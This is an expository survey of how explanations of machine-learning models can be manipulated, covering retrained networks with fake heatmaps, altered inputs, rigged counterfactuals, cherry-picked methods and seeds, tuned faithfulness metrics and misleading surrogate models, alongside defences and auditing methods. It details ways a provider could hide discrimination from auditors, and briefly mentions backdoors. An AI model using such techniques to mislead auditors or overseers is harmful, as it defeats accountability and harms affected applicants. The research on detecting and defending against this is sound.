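In a lending example with invented applicants, a linear model gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1, so its gradient reveals the discrimination. The bank then adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income. Since $0.4\,x_{\text{income}}-x_{\text{taxes}}$ is zero for every applicant, the bank can add 1,000 times this expression to the score without changing any decision. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes. Gender's share of the total absolute weight falls from 90% to less than 0.1%, and an applicant who sees the explanation would conclude that the decision was based on income and taxes.

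### Retraining a network to change its heatmaps

For a large neural network, nobody can write down the right term to add, but ordinary training can find a substitute. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, took three image classifiers that others had already trained on ImageNet and trained them further on the sum of two penalties:

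$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{C}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{F}$$

The first term penalises wrong classifications. The second penalises heatmaps that differ from what the attacker wants, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. One version of the attack aimed to make every heatmap highlight the frame of the image, whatever the image contained. Another lowered the heatmap scores of the pixels that had originally ranked highest, and a third moved the heatmap's centre as far as possible from its original position. The researchers ran each version against LRP and against Grad-CAM, which combines gradients with the activity of a late layer to produce a coarse heatmap. They counted how many of 10,000 unseen images had a heatmap that passed a cutoff for successful manipulation. The ranges below cover the three networks.

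| Aim of the manipulation | Grad-CAM | LRP |
|---|---|---|
| Highlight the frame | 82–97% | 27–88% |
| Suppress the top-ranked pixels | 96–99.9% | 54–96% |
| Move the heatmap's centre | 67–81% | 52–99.9% |

The researchers chose the cutoffs themselves, so the percentages are more useful for comparing manipulations than as absolute rates. The share of images classified correctly fell by only 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points across all the manipulated networks.

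Heo and his co-authors also tried to swap the explanations for two classes, using composite images that contained both an elephant and a fire engine. After they retrained VGG19 to manipulate its LRP explanations, the explanation for "elephant" highlighted the fire engine in about 95% of cases. The same attempt almost always failed on DenseNet121, so specific false explanations seem harder to produce than uninformative ones.

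After retraining, DenseNet121 still relied on much the same pixels, but its heatmaps highlighted other pixels. Heo and colleagues tested whether retraining had changed what the network relied on by disturbing pixels in the order of importance given by a heatmap and recording how fast the prediction weakened. When they followed the original heatmap, the retrained network's predictions weakened almost exactly as fast as the original network's. When they followed the new heatmap, the retrained network's predictions weakened more slowly than when they picked pixels at random.

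They also retrained a network that predicted people's income, a task closer to lending. According to LRP, the original network relied heavily on race and sex. LRP gave these features almost no importance in the retrained network, although its accuracy was essentially the same. A regulator who received only the retrained network could not compare it with the original.

Anders and colleagues trained networks to produce a more specific result, heatmaps in the shape of the number 42, while penalising any difference from the original network's outputs. On three standard image collections, the manipulated heatmaps scored about 0.8 for similarity to the target, where 1 means identical. They report a change in accuracy of about 0.2%. That figure fits the two simpler collections, MNIST and FashionMNIST, but accuracy fell by 0.4 to 0.9 points on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs.

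The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) now lists such retraining in a catalogue of ways to evaluate explanation methods. By this test, a method is less robust the more easily someone can change its output without changing the model's predictions.

### Keeping only the slopes along the data

As a remedy, Anders and colleagues propose projecting gradients onto the directions along the manifold. Two models that agree everywhere on the manifold have the same slopes along it, so their projected gradients are identical. In the loan example, projection gives weights of 0.9 for gender, 0.09 for income and 0.03 for taxes for both the original model and the manipulated one.

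The manifold of real data is unknown, so the method estimates it near each input. For MNIST and FashionMNIST, the researchers found an image's nearest neighbours in the training set and fitted a flat 30-dimensional surface through them. After projection onto this surface, the heatmaps of the original and manipulated networks looked much alike. An attacker who expects the projection can train against it, but in the researchers' tests, projected heatmaps were considerably harder to manipulate than ordinary ones.

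Fitting a surface through neighbours works only if the neighbours are slight variations of the image. In CIFAR-10, the images nearest to a photograph often show something quite different, so the researchers instead derived the surface from autoencoders, networks trained to compress and reconstruct images. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors, and they describe the task as computationally demanding and difficult for larger images such as ImageNet's. As with realistic sampling, an outsider would also need data like the model's training data.

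Projection cannot show which of two inseparable features a model uses, because it reports only what the data can determine. Better estimates wouldn't change this. Model $f$ in the loan example ignores the number of instalments, yet its projected gradient gives that feature half the credit. A bank could exploit this by adding ten fields that always match the applicant's gender and coding them the same way. The projected explanation of a model that used only gender would then divide the credit equally among eleven features, leaving gender with 9%. The recipient would have to recognise the other ten as gender under different names.

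### Small changes to the input

An attacker who cannot retrain the model may still be able to alter what goes into it. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for the barely visible change $\delta$ to an image that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathcal{D}\bigl(I(x),\,I(x+\delta)\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon \;\text{ and the same predicted label}$$

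Here $I$ is the explanation, $\mathcal{D}$ measures how much it changes, and $\epsilon$ caps the change to any single pixel value. The search takes up to 300 small steps and, among the altered images that still get the original label, keeps the one whose explanation changed most. The researchers tested it on 512 ImageNet photographs and on CIFAR-10 against three attribution methods. In their example heatmaps, the highlighted area moved from the object to areas a person would not consider relevant, although no pixel value changed by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

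Explanations that cite training examples instead of features have the same weakness. Influence functions estimate which training examples most shaped a prediction. Ghorbani and colleagues trained a network to distinguish roses from sunflowers, then altered test images to reduce the influence of the three training images that had mattered most. They found these explanations similarly fragile. The researchers worry most about medicine, where a doctor might choose a biopsy site from a heatmap. An altered image could change the heatmap but not the diagnosis, so the diagnosis would not alert anyone to the problem.

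Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went from disturbing a heatmap to dictating it. Their search minimises

$$\|h(x_{\text{adv}})-h^t\|^2+\gamma\,\|g(x_{\text{adv}})-g(x)\|^2$$

where $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the altered image, $h^t$ the heatmap the attacker wants and $g$ the vector of outputs for all classes. One altered photograph got a heatmap that read "this explanation was manipulated". In the main experiment, they took 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs for each of six explanation methods and gave one photograph the heatmap of the other, for instance a dog the heatmap of a cat. Every photograph kept its classification, and the outputs typically moved by about a thousandth. Three other networks gave comparable results.

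### Curvature and smoothing

These attacks need no empty directions in the data. They work because the slopes of a neural network can change abruptly from one point to the next. A simple case is a model that returns the larger of two features, which a network can compute with the ReLU function from the fooling circuit:

$$\max(x_1,x_2)=x_1+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$$

At (1.01, 1.00), the output is 1.01 and the gradient is (1, 0), so the first feature gets all the credit. Changing each feature by 0.01, to (1.00, 1.01), leaves the output at 1.01 but changes the gradient to (0, 1), so the second feature gets all the credit.

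Inputs that share an output form a contour, and the gradient is at right angles to it, just as the steepest way up a hill crosses the contour lines on a map. An attacker can keep the prediction the same by moving the input along the contour, and the gradient changes direction as the contour bends. In a ReLU network, contours consist of flat pieces that meet at sharp corners, and the gradient changes direction suddenly at each corner.

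Dombrowski and colleagues made this precise for networks that replace ReLU with softplus, a rounded version of it:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\bigl(1+e^{\beta z}\bigr)$$

A large $\beta$ makes softplus almost indistinguishable from ReLU, and a small one rounds the corners more. If $p$ and $p_0$ are two nearby inputs on the same contour and $h$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, then, as long as the slopes do not come too close to zero,

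$$\|h(p)-h(p_0)\|\le|\lambda_{\max}|\,d(p,p_0)\le\beta\,C\,d(p,p_0)$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sharpest curvature nearby, $d$ is the distance along the contour and $C$ depends on the network's weights. Halving $\beta$ halves the limit on how far the explanation can turn. The distance along a winding contour can be much longer than the straight line between the two inputs, so images that look the same may still have very different explanations.

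The defence is to use the original network for predictions and compute the explanation from a copy with softplus and a $\beta$ of around 1. In the two-feature model, this changes the gradients to roughly (0.5025, 0.4975) and (0.4975, 0.5025), so they are nearly the same at both points. On manipulated photographs, lowering $\beta$ restored the original heatmap for every method tested. SmoothGrad, an older technique that averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input, had a similar effect but needed 10 to 50 times as many passes through the network. Attackers who knew about the smoothing could target the smoothed explanation directly. They were much less successful than when they targeted the unsmoothed explanation, but smoothing does not rule out manipulation.

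Smoothing also changes what the explanation describes. At (1.01, 1.00), a tiny change to the second feature does not affect the larger of the two, but the smoothed gradient still gives the second feature almost half the credit. The smoothed gradient can reasonably summarise the model's behaviour around that point, but it does not exactly describe the model at the point itself.

Smoothing also doesn't necessarily help against a manipulated model. The contours of model $g$ in the loan example are straight, so there are no corners to round off, and averaging its gradient over noisy copies of the input still gives (−9, 10). In large networks, averaging does seem to make manipulation harder. To make SmoothGrad's heatmaps look convincingly wrong, Heo and colleagues had to accept a drop of about 10% in VGG19's top-five accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the right class is among the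 model's top five.

### Counterfactuals that are cheaper for one group

Counterfactual explanations have a related weakness. The search that Wachter and her co-authors use starts from the applicant's record and moves step by step until it reaches a local minimum. Searches that start from two similar records can reach different minima and so produce different counterfactuals.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, trained models to exploit this. They imagine a lender that wants to favour men and an auditor who checks whether refused men and women would have to make equally large changes to get a loan. The auditor measures the size of a change as the distance $d(x,A(x))$ between the applicant's record $x$ and the counterfactual $A(x)$ found from it. The model passes the audit if the average distances for the two groups, $\mathbb{E}_{\text{women}}[d(x,A(x))]$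 and $\mathbb{E}_{\text{men}}[d(x,A(x))]$, differ by less than a set threshold.

The lender trains the model together with a small fixed change $\delta$. The first stage of training keeps the model accurate while finding a $\delta$ that, when added to refused men's records, would get them approved. The second stage adjusts the model so that searches from the true records $x$ return changes that are about equally difficult for both groups, while searches from $x+\delta$ return much easier changes for men. An auditor who runs the standard method therefore finds little difference between the groups. When a man asks the lender for an explanation, the lender first adds $\delta$ to his record, for instance by changing his age by half a year, and the search returns a much easier way to get approved.

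The researchers tested four search methods, including the original one and DiCE, which returns several counterfactuals at once. The clearest results come from the Communities and Crime data, where the desired prediction was a low risk of violent crime and the disadvantaged group was majority-Black communities. The table shows how much, on average, an input had to change to get a favourable prediction.

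| | Wachter's method | Sparse variant | Prototype-guided | DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-Black communities | 35.7 | 54.2 | 22.4 | 49.6 |
| Other communities | 35.3 | 52.1 | 22.7 | 42.6 |
| Other communities, after adding $\delta$ | 1.8 | 22.6 | 8.5 | 9.6 |

Under Wachter's method, the hidden change cut the favoured group's distance to a favourable prediction by a factor of 20, while the distances an auditor would see differed by about 1% between groups. Under the other three methods, it cut the distance by a factor of 2.3 to 4.5. With DiCE, the visible distances differed by 7 points, which a careful auditor might question. On German Credit, the reduction was only about twofold, probably because the search could use 7 features instead of 99. The manipulated models classified between 77.9% and 81.1% of the communities correctly, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary model, so the claim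 of no accuracy loss in the paper's introduction is slightly too strong.

Here the model itself has been built so that the official search misses the easier way to change the prediction, which differs from a lender picking a convenient answer from several valid ones. The counterfactuals found after adding $\delta$ are not noticeably odd either, as they were more typical of real communities than those found without it.

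An auditor can make the manipulation harder by starting the counterfactual search from a less predictable point. When Slack and colleagues added random noise to the starting point, the advantage under Wachter's method shrank from 20-fold to 1.2-fold, and the manipulated model's accuracy fell to 75.3%. Starting from a completely random record left a 4.3-fold advantage. Searching over fewer features and using a model with a quarter of the parameters also weakened the attack, but accuracy dropped from 80% to 72% with the smaller model.

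The attack assumes the lender knows which search method the auditor will use. Slack and colleagues think this is realistic because public agencies often publish their tests, but they did not check whether a model built to deceive one method also deceives another. They tested only neural networks, so it is unclear whether a lender could carry out the attack with a random forest like the one in the opening example.

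### Training networks to resist altered inputs

Developers have a standard defence against inputs that someone has altered to change a prediction. In adversarial training, they attack their own network during training and teach it the correct labels for the altered inputs. Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, examined whether a version that also takes explanations into account protects them better. In its simplest form, the network learns to minimise

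$$\mathrm{CE}\bigl(f_\theta(\tilde x),\,y\bigr)+\lambda\,d\bigl(h_\theta(\tilde x),\,h_{\hat\theta}(x)\bigr)$$

The first term penalises a wrong label for the altered image $\tilde x$. The second penalises any difference between the heatmap for $\tilde x$ and the heatmap that the original network $\hat\theta$ gave for the unaltered image $x$. Without that fixed reference, a network could minimise the second term by producing the same useless heatmap for every image.

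Noppel compared three ordinary forms of adversarial training with four that take explanations into account. The attacks were designed to make Grad-CAM highlight a square, to distort its heatmap in any way, or to change the label with or without changing the heatmap. Seven people judged whether heatmaps in a sample were close enough to the square, and Noppel set the cutoff that best matched their judgements.

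Across the attacks that changed the label, the new training raised accuracy on altered images from zero to at least 25%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by roughly 5 to 21 points. Ordinary adversarial training, which ignores explanations, protected models against these attacks about as well or better. The new versions were consistently better only in accuracy on unaltered images, and they took around 600 seconds for each pass through the training data, compared with about 95 for ordinary adversarial training.

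The defenses differed most against attacks that kept the predicted label but forced the heatmap to show a square. Ordinary adversarial training stopped all of these attacks. Three of the four explanation-aware methods failed when Noppel trained them on attacks that keep the label, and against two of these three, the attack succeeded at least 98% of the time. Oddly, after training on attacks that change the label, the same three methods failed in at most 2% of cases. One plausible reason is that training on attacks that keep the label does not teach the network to keep its predictions stable, and stable predictions may keep the heatmap stable. Noppel regards the cause as an open question. The experiments covered only CIFAR-10, one small network and Grad-CAM, so the methods might rank differently in other settings.

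Adversarial training protects a network against tampered inputs, but it doesn't stop whoever trains the network from manipulating its explanations. Heo and colleagues used adversarial training on a network before and during their manipulation of its explanations, and Grad-CAM still ended up highlighting the frame. Whoever trains a model can also plant a backdoor, so that its explanations look normal until an input contains a chosen pattern. In the loan case, the bank usually trains the model.

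## Choosing among explanation methods, settings and runs

A bank can influence the explanation for a refusal without changing its model or the applicant's record. Explanation methods have settings that neither the model nor the data determine, and different settings can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

### Reference points and missing features

The model $f(a,b)=ab$ multiplies two features, so its output for the input (2, 3) is 6. The Shapley formula can divide the 6 between $a$ and $b$ only after someone has decided what the model should return when a feature is missing. The simplest rule replaces the missing feature with its value at a fixed reference point. The table shows the results for three reference points, all with an output of 0.

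| Reference point | Output with only $a$ known | Output with only $b$ known | Credit for $a$ | Credit for $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| (0, 3) | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

With the reference point (1, 0), adding $a$ first leaves the output at 0, while adding it after $b$ raises the output from 3 to 6, so $a$ gets the average of the two increases, 1.5. Every row is a correct application of the formula, and its credits add up to 6. But depending on the row, a reader would conclude that the two features matter equally, that $b$ matters three times as much as $a$, or that $b$ does not matter at all.

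SHAP usually averages over many reference records, so whoever runs it has to choose which records to use. In a toy example from Bordt and colleagues, switching from one population group's records to everyone's moved almost all the credit from one feature to another. This choice can hide discrimination. If a bank compares a woman it refused only with other women, replacing her gender with theirs changes nothing, so gender gets zero credit however heavily the model relies on it.

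Whoever runs SHAP can also choose how it handles missing features. Suppose the bank that records a loan's length both in months and as a number of monthly instalments uses a model that simply returns the number of months. The average loan lasts 20 months and an applicant wants 48, so SHAP has to divide a difference of 28 between the two features. If it fills in missing values as if the features were independent, months gets 28 and instalments gets 0. If it instead averages the output over people who share the applicant's known values, each feature gets 14, because 48 instalments always mean 48 months. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the two rules agree only when the features are independent.

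### Neighbourhoods, bins and seeds

LIME's attributions depend on the width of its neighbourhood. Suppose a risk score depends only on age, falling by two points a year until 40 and rising by one point a year after that. For a 42-year-old, the slope is +1 if the neighbourhood runs from 41 to 43, but about −0.3 if it weights all ages from 22 to 62 equally, so the choice of width determines whether being older appears to raise or lower the risk. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have found principled ways to set the width, but a provider is free to ignore them.

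Even preparing the data can change the explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested the effect of grouping the values of one continuous feature into bins while keeping the prediction model fixed. The predicted class changed in at most 5.8% of cases, but in up to 94% the SHAP values changed considerably while the class stayed the same. The changes mostly affected the size of the attributions, not which feature ranked first, so a letter that gave only the main reason would often have stayed the same.

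In that study, rerunning LIME with nothing else changed altered its ranking more than binning did. LIME draws its altered copies at random, and which copies it gets depends on the seed, the number that starts the random draws. Versions of SHAP that use sampling have the same problem. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a credit decision for which two seeds produce two different sets of "important" features.

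*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) found, across several datasets and models, that rerunning SHAP on the same model and input changed the top-ranked features, sometimes including the first, even when the model was highly confident in its prediction. Better sampling did not eliminate these changes. Condensing the reference data into a few clusters made the runs more alike, but the results could differ from those for the full data. However, *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) reports that SHAP's values hardly varied between runs on two of its datasets.

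Where explanations do vary between runs, a provider does not need many runs to exploit the variation. For example, if the feature that a bank wants to hide drops out of the top three in one run out of ten, twenty runs give the bank an 88% chance of at least one explanation without that feature in the top three.

### Counterfactuals for one refused applicant

Counterfactual algorithms look for a small change that reverses the decision, but they measure "small" differently. Some minimise the total distance between the original and changed records (proximity), some minimise the number of features that change (sparsity), and some give priority to results that resemble real people's records (plausibility). Goethals and colleagues ran a range of algorithms on one refused applicant from the Australian Credit dataset, which has 14 features. They list nine algorithms in their table but give the number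 as ten in their text.

| Algorithm | Features changed | Which features |
|---|---|---|
| DiCE | 1 | other investments |
| SEDC | 1 | bank account |
| CBR | 2 | bank account, residence time |
| NICE, for sparsity | 4 | residence time, job status, employment time, savings |
| NICE, for proximity | 5 | age, residence time, job status, employment time, savings |
| NICE, for plausibility | 7 | age, residence time, home status, occupation, employment time, housing expense, savings |
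| NICE, without these goals | 8 | the seven above and job status |
| WIT | 14 | all, including sex |
| GeCo | – | found no counterfactual |

Each of the eight counterfactuals would have reversed the refusal. DiCE and SEDC each changed only one feature, but not the same one. SEDC changed only the bank account, which shows that CBR's counterfactual includes an unnecessary change. Goethals and her co-authors conclude that a provider can bring any feature into the explanation by switching algorithms. For sex and three other features, the provider would have to use WIT, which changed every feature. Keeping a feature out is easier, because for every feature, at least one algorithm left it unchanged.

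One applicant is limited evidence, but Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024) ran a much larger comparison in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*. They applied ten counterfactual methods and two other methods to two types of model on 40 datasets, producing more than 192,000 explanations. They found high levels of disagreement and confirmed that a provider with several counterfactuals to choose from can include or exclude particular features. How much the explanations disagreed depended mainly on the dataset and the type of algorithm.

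A provider can choose among different explanations even with a single algorithm. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in the German Credit data, using a common type of model. Wachter and colleagues noted in their original proposal that many counterfactuals may exist, and suggested that giving a recipient several diverse ones may help more than giving only the closest.

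### How often methods disagree and how practitioners choose

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They first interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 said they almost always use several methods to explain the same prediction and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists meant that the explanations had different top features, or the same features in a different order or with opposite signs. One described a loan denial where a bankruptcy contributed to the denial in one explanation and weighed against it in another. Almost all considered the raw numbers incomparable, since LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP returns shares of an output.

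The researchers turned these criteria into measures. If $T_a$ and $T_b$ are the sets of the $k$ highest-ranked features in two explanations, then

$$\text{feature agreement}=\frac{|T_a\cap T_b|}{k}$$

Rank agreement counts only the shared features that have the same position in both rankings, and sign agreement counts only those with the same sign. If one method's top three features are loan length, account balance and credit history, in that order, and another's are account balance, loan length and savings, their feature agreement is 2/3 and their rank agreement is 0.

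They then compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP (a sampling version of SHAP) and four based on gradients. For the methods that depend on a sample size, they drew enough samples that adding more hardly changed the explanations, so random seeds are not the main cause of the disagreements. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Agreement on which features were in the top five looked better, but there were only seven features, so two random rankings would already share about 71% of their top five on average. Disagreement was sometimes stronger on German Credit, which has 20 features.

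Agreement between methods varied widely with the type of data. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely on which image patches mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. But two of the gradient methods, which rank individual pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001 with each other. On tabular data, methods that work in similar ways, such as the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, tended to agree.

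To find out how people choose, the researchers showed 25 academics and industry practitioners pairs of explanations selected for strong disagreement. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the pairs that included it, but gradient times input in only 7%. In about a third of cases, they gave general reasons for preferring a method, such as its theory or how recently it was published. In another third, they picked the explanation that better matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations over faithful ones, and would lead people to reject a correct explanation of a model that behaves strangely.

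The researchers also asked how participants handle disagreements in their everyday work. Of the 14 who had met them, half relied on personal rules of thumb, such as using a favourite method, 36% had no clear way to decide, and 14% would use a measure such as fidelity. The paper's statement that 86% of participants use such heuristics or are uncertain is therefore based on 12 people.

*XALIGN* (2026), which includes a German Credit case study, reports that two versions of SHAP and LIME still sometimes disagree on the direction or size of a feature value's effect. It treats agreement across methods as informative, but *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) lets developers control how much explanation methods disagree when they train a model. When two methods agree on a model trained this way, an outsider learns little about whether either is faithful.

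### Whether one attribution is correct

Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single correct attribution that a regulator could require while treating the others as errors. LIME approximates the model's slope around the applicant, SHAP compares the applicant with a reference population, and other methods retrain the model without a feature or measure how far a feature would have to change to reverse the decision. These are all reasonable ways to define a feature's importance, but they produce different results. Tests can rule out methods whose results do not depend on the model, but cannot establish which of the remaining ones is "more correct". The researchers compare this to clustering data, where several groupings may be equally legitimate.

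The multiplication example supports them. Nothing about the function $ab$ makes (0, 0) a better reference point than (1, 0).

The usual reply is that correctness depends on what one requires of an explanation. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, asking which of two explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms, or formal requirements, one prefers. It cites a proof that no attribution method can satisfy even a small set of reasonable requirements, so one must choose which to give up. Krishna and colleagues likewise recommend deciding what an explanation is for before selecting a method. They point to later work by Han and co-authors, who define the goal as approximating the model over a stated range of inputs and choose the method that does this most faithfully. The range matters because, according to the summary of Han's work in *Position* (2026), no single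 method can do this for every model and input.

Stating the question settles some of the earlier examples. If an applicant asks which recorded values the model uses to compute the score, months gets 28 and instalments gets 0. If a woman who was refused asks why she was treated differently from men with otherwise identical records, those men are the right reference group, and gender must get the whole difference. Two explanations with different reference groups answer different questions, so a conflict between them is not evidence that either is wrong.

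This reply is convincing when the recipient or a regulator chooses the question. It is much weaker when the bank can look at the possible explanations first and then choose a question to fit the one it prefers. Even when the question is fixed, explanations still vary between random seeds.

### Defining and detecting cherry-picking

It is hard to prove that a provider selected a convenient explanation unless someone defines which one it should have returned. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) consider all the explanations that the provider could have given an applicant $x$, using any of its methods on any of its models. They count each random seed as a separate method. They rank these explanations by a utility function $u(x,e)$, with a fixed rule for ties, and call an explanation $e$ cherry-picked if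 it does not rank first.

In their example, a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000 has applied for a loan. The model refuses her but would approve any of five altered records:

| Option | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Features changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €28,000 | male | temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 |
| 2 | €30,000 | female | permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
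| 3 | €26,000 | female | permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
| 4 | €35,000 | male | temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
| 5 | €30,000 | male | permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

If the provider's rule is to change as few features as possible, it should return option 1, which reveals the effect of gender. Returning option 3 instead is cherry-picking. But the provider can then claim that its rule was to minimise the distance between records, with every feature scaled from 0 to 1, and that rule ranks option 3 first. Hinns and colleagues call this kind of concealment "omittance". The provider can also choose the scaling. If it scaled income over a range of €100,000 instead of the €10,000 in the example, option 1 would be closest again.

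The definition has a weak point. A provider that sincerely prefers explanations that don't mention gender could write this preference into its utility function, and its explanations would then always rank first. Hinns and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the provider has fixed a sound procedure without regard to the results, but leave each field to decide what counts as sound.

They then tested how well an auditor could detect cherry-picking, using census data, a random forest and DiCE. The provider avoided counterfactuals that changed sex, relationship or marital status. At the highest level of access, the auditor had the provider's code, model, seeds and stated utility function. When the provider claimed to minimise distance, the auditor exposed the cherry-picking by rerunning the procedure and finding closer counterfactuals than those reported. When the provider claimed to minimise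 the number of changes, many counterfactuals tied, so the cherry-picking was harder to detect. The auditor found nothing wrong when checking the first 10 people, but checking the first 100 revealed 8 for whom a better explanation existed. Even if the rerun matched the reported explanations perfectly, this would show only that the stated procedure could have produced them. The provider may have tried other seeds or methods without disclosing them.

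At the middle level, the auditor lacks part of the procedure, such as the seeds. The researchers ran DiCE in 100 pairs, where one run could change any feature and the other could not change the sensitive ones, and averaged each run's results over 500 people. In 25 pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features, so the cherry-picked explanations looked better by this measure than the unrestricted ones. This can happen because DiCE stops at the first counterfactual it finds, and a smaller search space can prevent some unnecessary changes. Differences between seeds were often larger than the effect of cherry-picking, and differences between versions of DiCE were larger still.

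These tests used standard measures of quality. An auditor with 500 explanations could also count how many change the applicant's sex. A count of zero would look suspicious if unrestricted runs regularly changed it, but the bank could answer that it leaves out features applicants cannot change.

At the lowest level, people have only the explanations, as when refused applicants pool their letters. Hinns and colleagues prove that detection is then impossible if nothing limits which models and methods the provider might have used, because any explanation could have come from some combination of the two. Detection can become possible if the provider has said what type of model it uses. Suppose a bank says that it uses a linear scorecard, but some letters tell women to earn more than €50,000 and others tell men to earn less than that. In a linear model, more income always pushes the score in the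 same direction, so the letters cannot all come from the model the bank describes.

### Tuning the metrics that rank methods

A provider might defend its choice of method by citing a high faithfulness score. But there are many faithfulness metrics, and *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* observes that having so many leaves users unsure how to proceed. The metrics also have their own settings.

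Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, studied the usual deletion test on image classifiers. The test replaces pixels in the order an explanation ranks them, and the explanation scores better when the area under the curve of the model's outputs is smaller. Whoever runs the test has to decide how many pixels to replace at a time, what to replace them with and whether to put the attributions on a common scale first. There is no correct explanation to check these decisions against.

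On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the plain gradient heatmap scored best when the researchers replaced pixels with random noise, but LRP scored best when they blurred the pixels. Both replacements are common in the literature.

The researchers then searched 18 combinations of ordinary settings for the one that most favoured a chosen method over its rivals. The table shows their results for a collection of small chest X-rays. Lower scores are better.

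| Settings | LRP | Gradient heatmap | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | **21.31** | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| Tuned for LRP | **43.53** | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Tuned for gradient heatmaps | 25.86 | **19.61** | 19.99 |
| Tuned for KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | **19.55** |

Each method ranked first under the settings tuned for it. Under the settings tuned for LRP, LRP's score was twice as bad as usual, but the other methods' scores worsened even more. On ImageNet, tuning had less effect. The gradient heatmap ranked first whichever method the researchers tuned the settings for, although its lead over KernelSHAP could shrink from 3% to less than 1%.

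As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods under every acceptable combination of settings and averaging the ranks. This leaves less room for tuning but takes far more computation. In their own test, it hardly separated the methods. On a scale where lower is better, the average ranks were 0.29 for LRP, 0.31 for KernelSHAP and 0.41 for gradient heatmaps, with standard deviations of 0.14 to 0.31. Someone still has to decide which settings are acceptable, and the researchers warn that a badly chosen list could make manipulation easier.

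## Simple stand-in models that leave out the deciding feature

A bank can publish a surrogate, such as a short list of rules, that imitates its model for all applicants, instead of explaining one refusal at a time. Developers usually judge a surrogate by its fidelity, which measures how closely its decisions match the model's, not whether it uses the same features.

### Perfect fidelity with the wrong feature

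Lakkaraju and Bastani, in *How do I fool you?*, proved that even a surrogate with 100% fidelity can give the wrong reason. Their example has a feature $x_1$ that people accept in a decision and a feature $x_2$ that they want to prohibit. The values of $x_1$ follow a normal distribution around zero, and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. The model $B$ and the surrogate $E$ are

$$B(x_1,x_2)=\mathbb{1}[x_2\ge 0],\qquad E(x_1,x_2)=\mathbb{1}[x_1\ge 0]$$

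where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Since $x_1=x_2$ for everyone, the two conditions always hold for the same people. The disagreement $L(E,B)$ is therefore zero and the fidelity is 100%, although the model uses only the prohibited feature and the surrogate only the permitted one.

The model and the surrogate agree on every real record, just as the two loan models agreed on every applicant. They differ only on artificial records such as $(1,-1)$, for which $B$ returns 0 and $E$ returns 1. Schneider, Meske and Vlachos proved in *Deceptive AI Explanations* that an explanation cannot hide a feature's influence from someone who has two records that differ only in that feature and received different decisions. They add that the data may not contain such a pair. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's example, the data cannot contain one, so an auditor would have to make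 up a record and run the model on it. This requires access to the model, and a model with two rules could recognise the record as artificial.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, go further and argue that no post-hoc method can certify that a model's reasoning is fair. In their view, whether the reasoning is fair depends on what would happen if someone's protected attribute were different, which existing records cannot establish without further assumptions about causes. This argument is convincing when an auditor has only records and decisions, but less so when the auditor can run the model freely, because the output for $(1,-1)$ would show which of the two features $B$ uses.

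### Features that overlap only partly

Real features rarely match perfectly, so Lakkaraju and Bastani proved a second theorem for imperfect overlap. It assumes that a reader trusts the model if the surrogate includes the features they want, leaves out the ones they want to prohibit, and disagrees with the model in at most a share $\epsilon_+$ of cases. Let $E_+$ be a surrogate that meets the reader's conditions on features. The theorem limits how often it disagrees with the model:

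$$L(E_+,B)\le L(E,B)+2\epsilon_R+\epsilon_A$$

$E$ is the best surrogate with no restriction on features. $B_+$ is the complex model closest to $B$ that uses only features the reader would accept. The restriction error $\epsilon_R$ is how often $B_+$ and $B$ disagree. The last term, $\epsilon_A$, is the fidelity lost by requiring a surrogate of $B_+$ to use only acceptable features too. If the right-hand side is no larger than $\epsilon_+$, the reader will accept $E_+$ and trust a model they would have rejected had they known its features.

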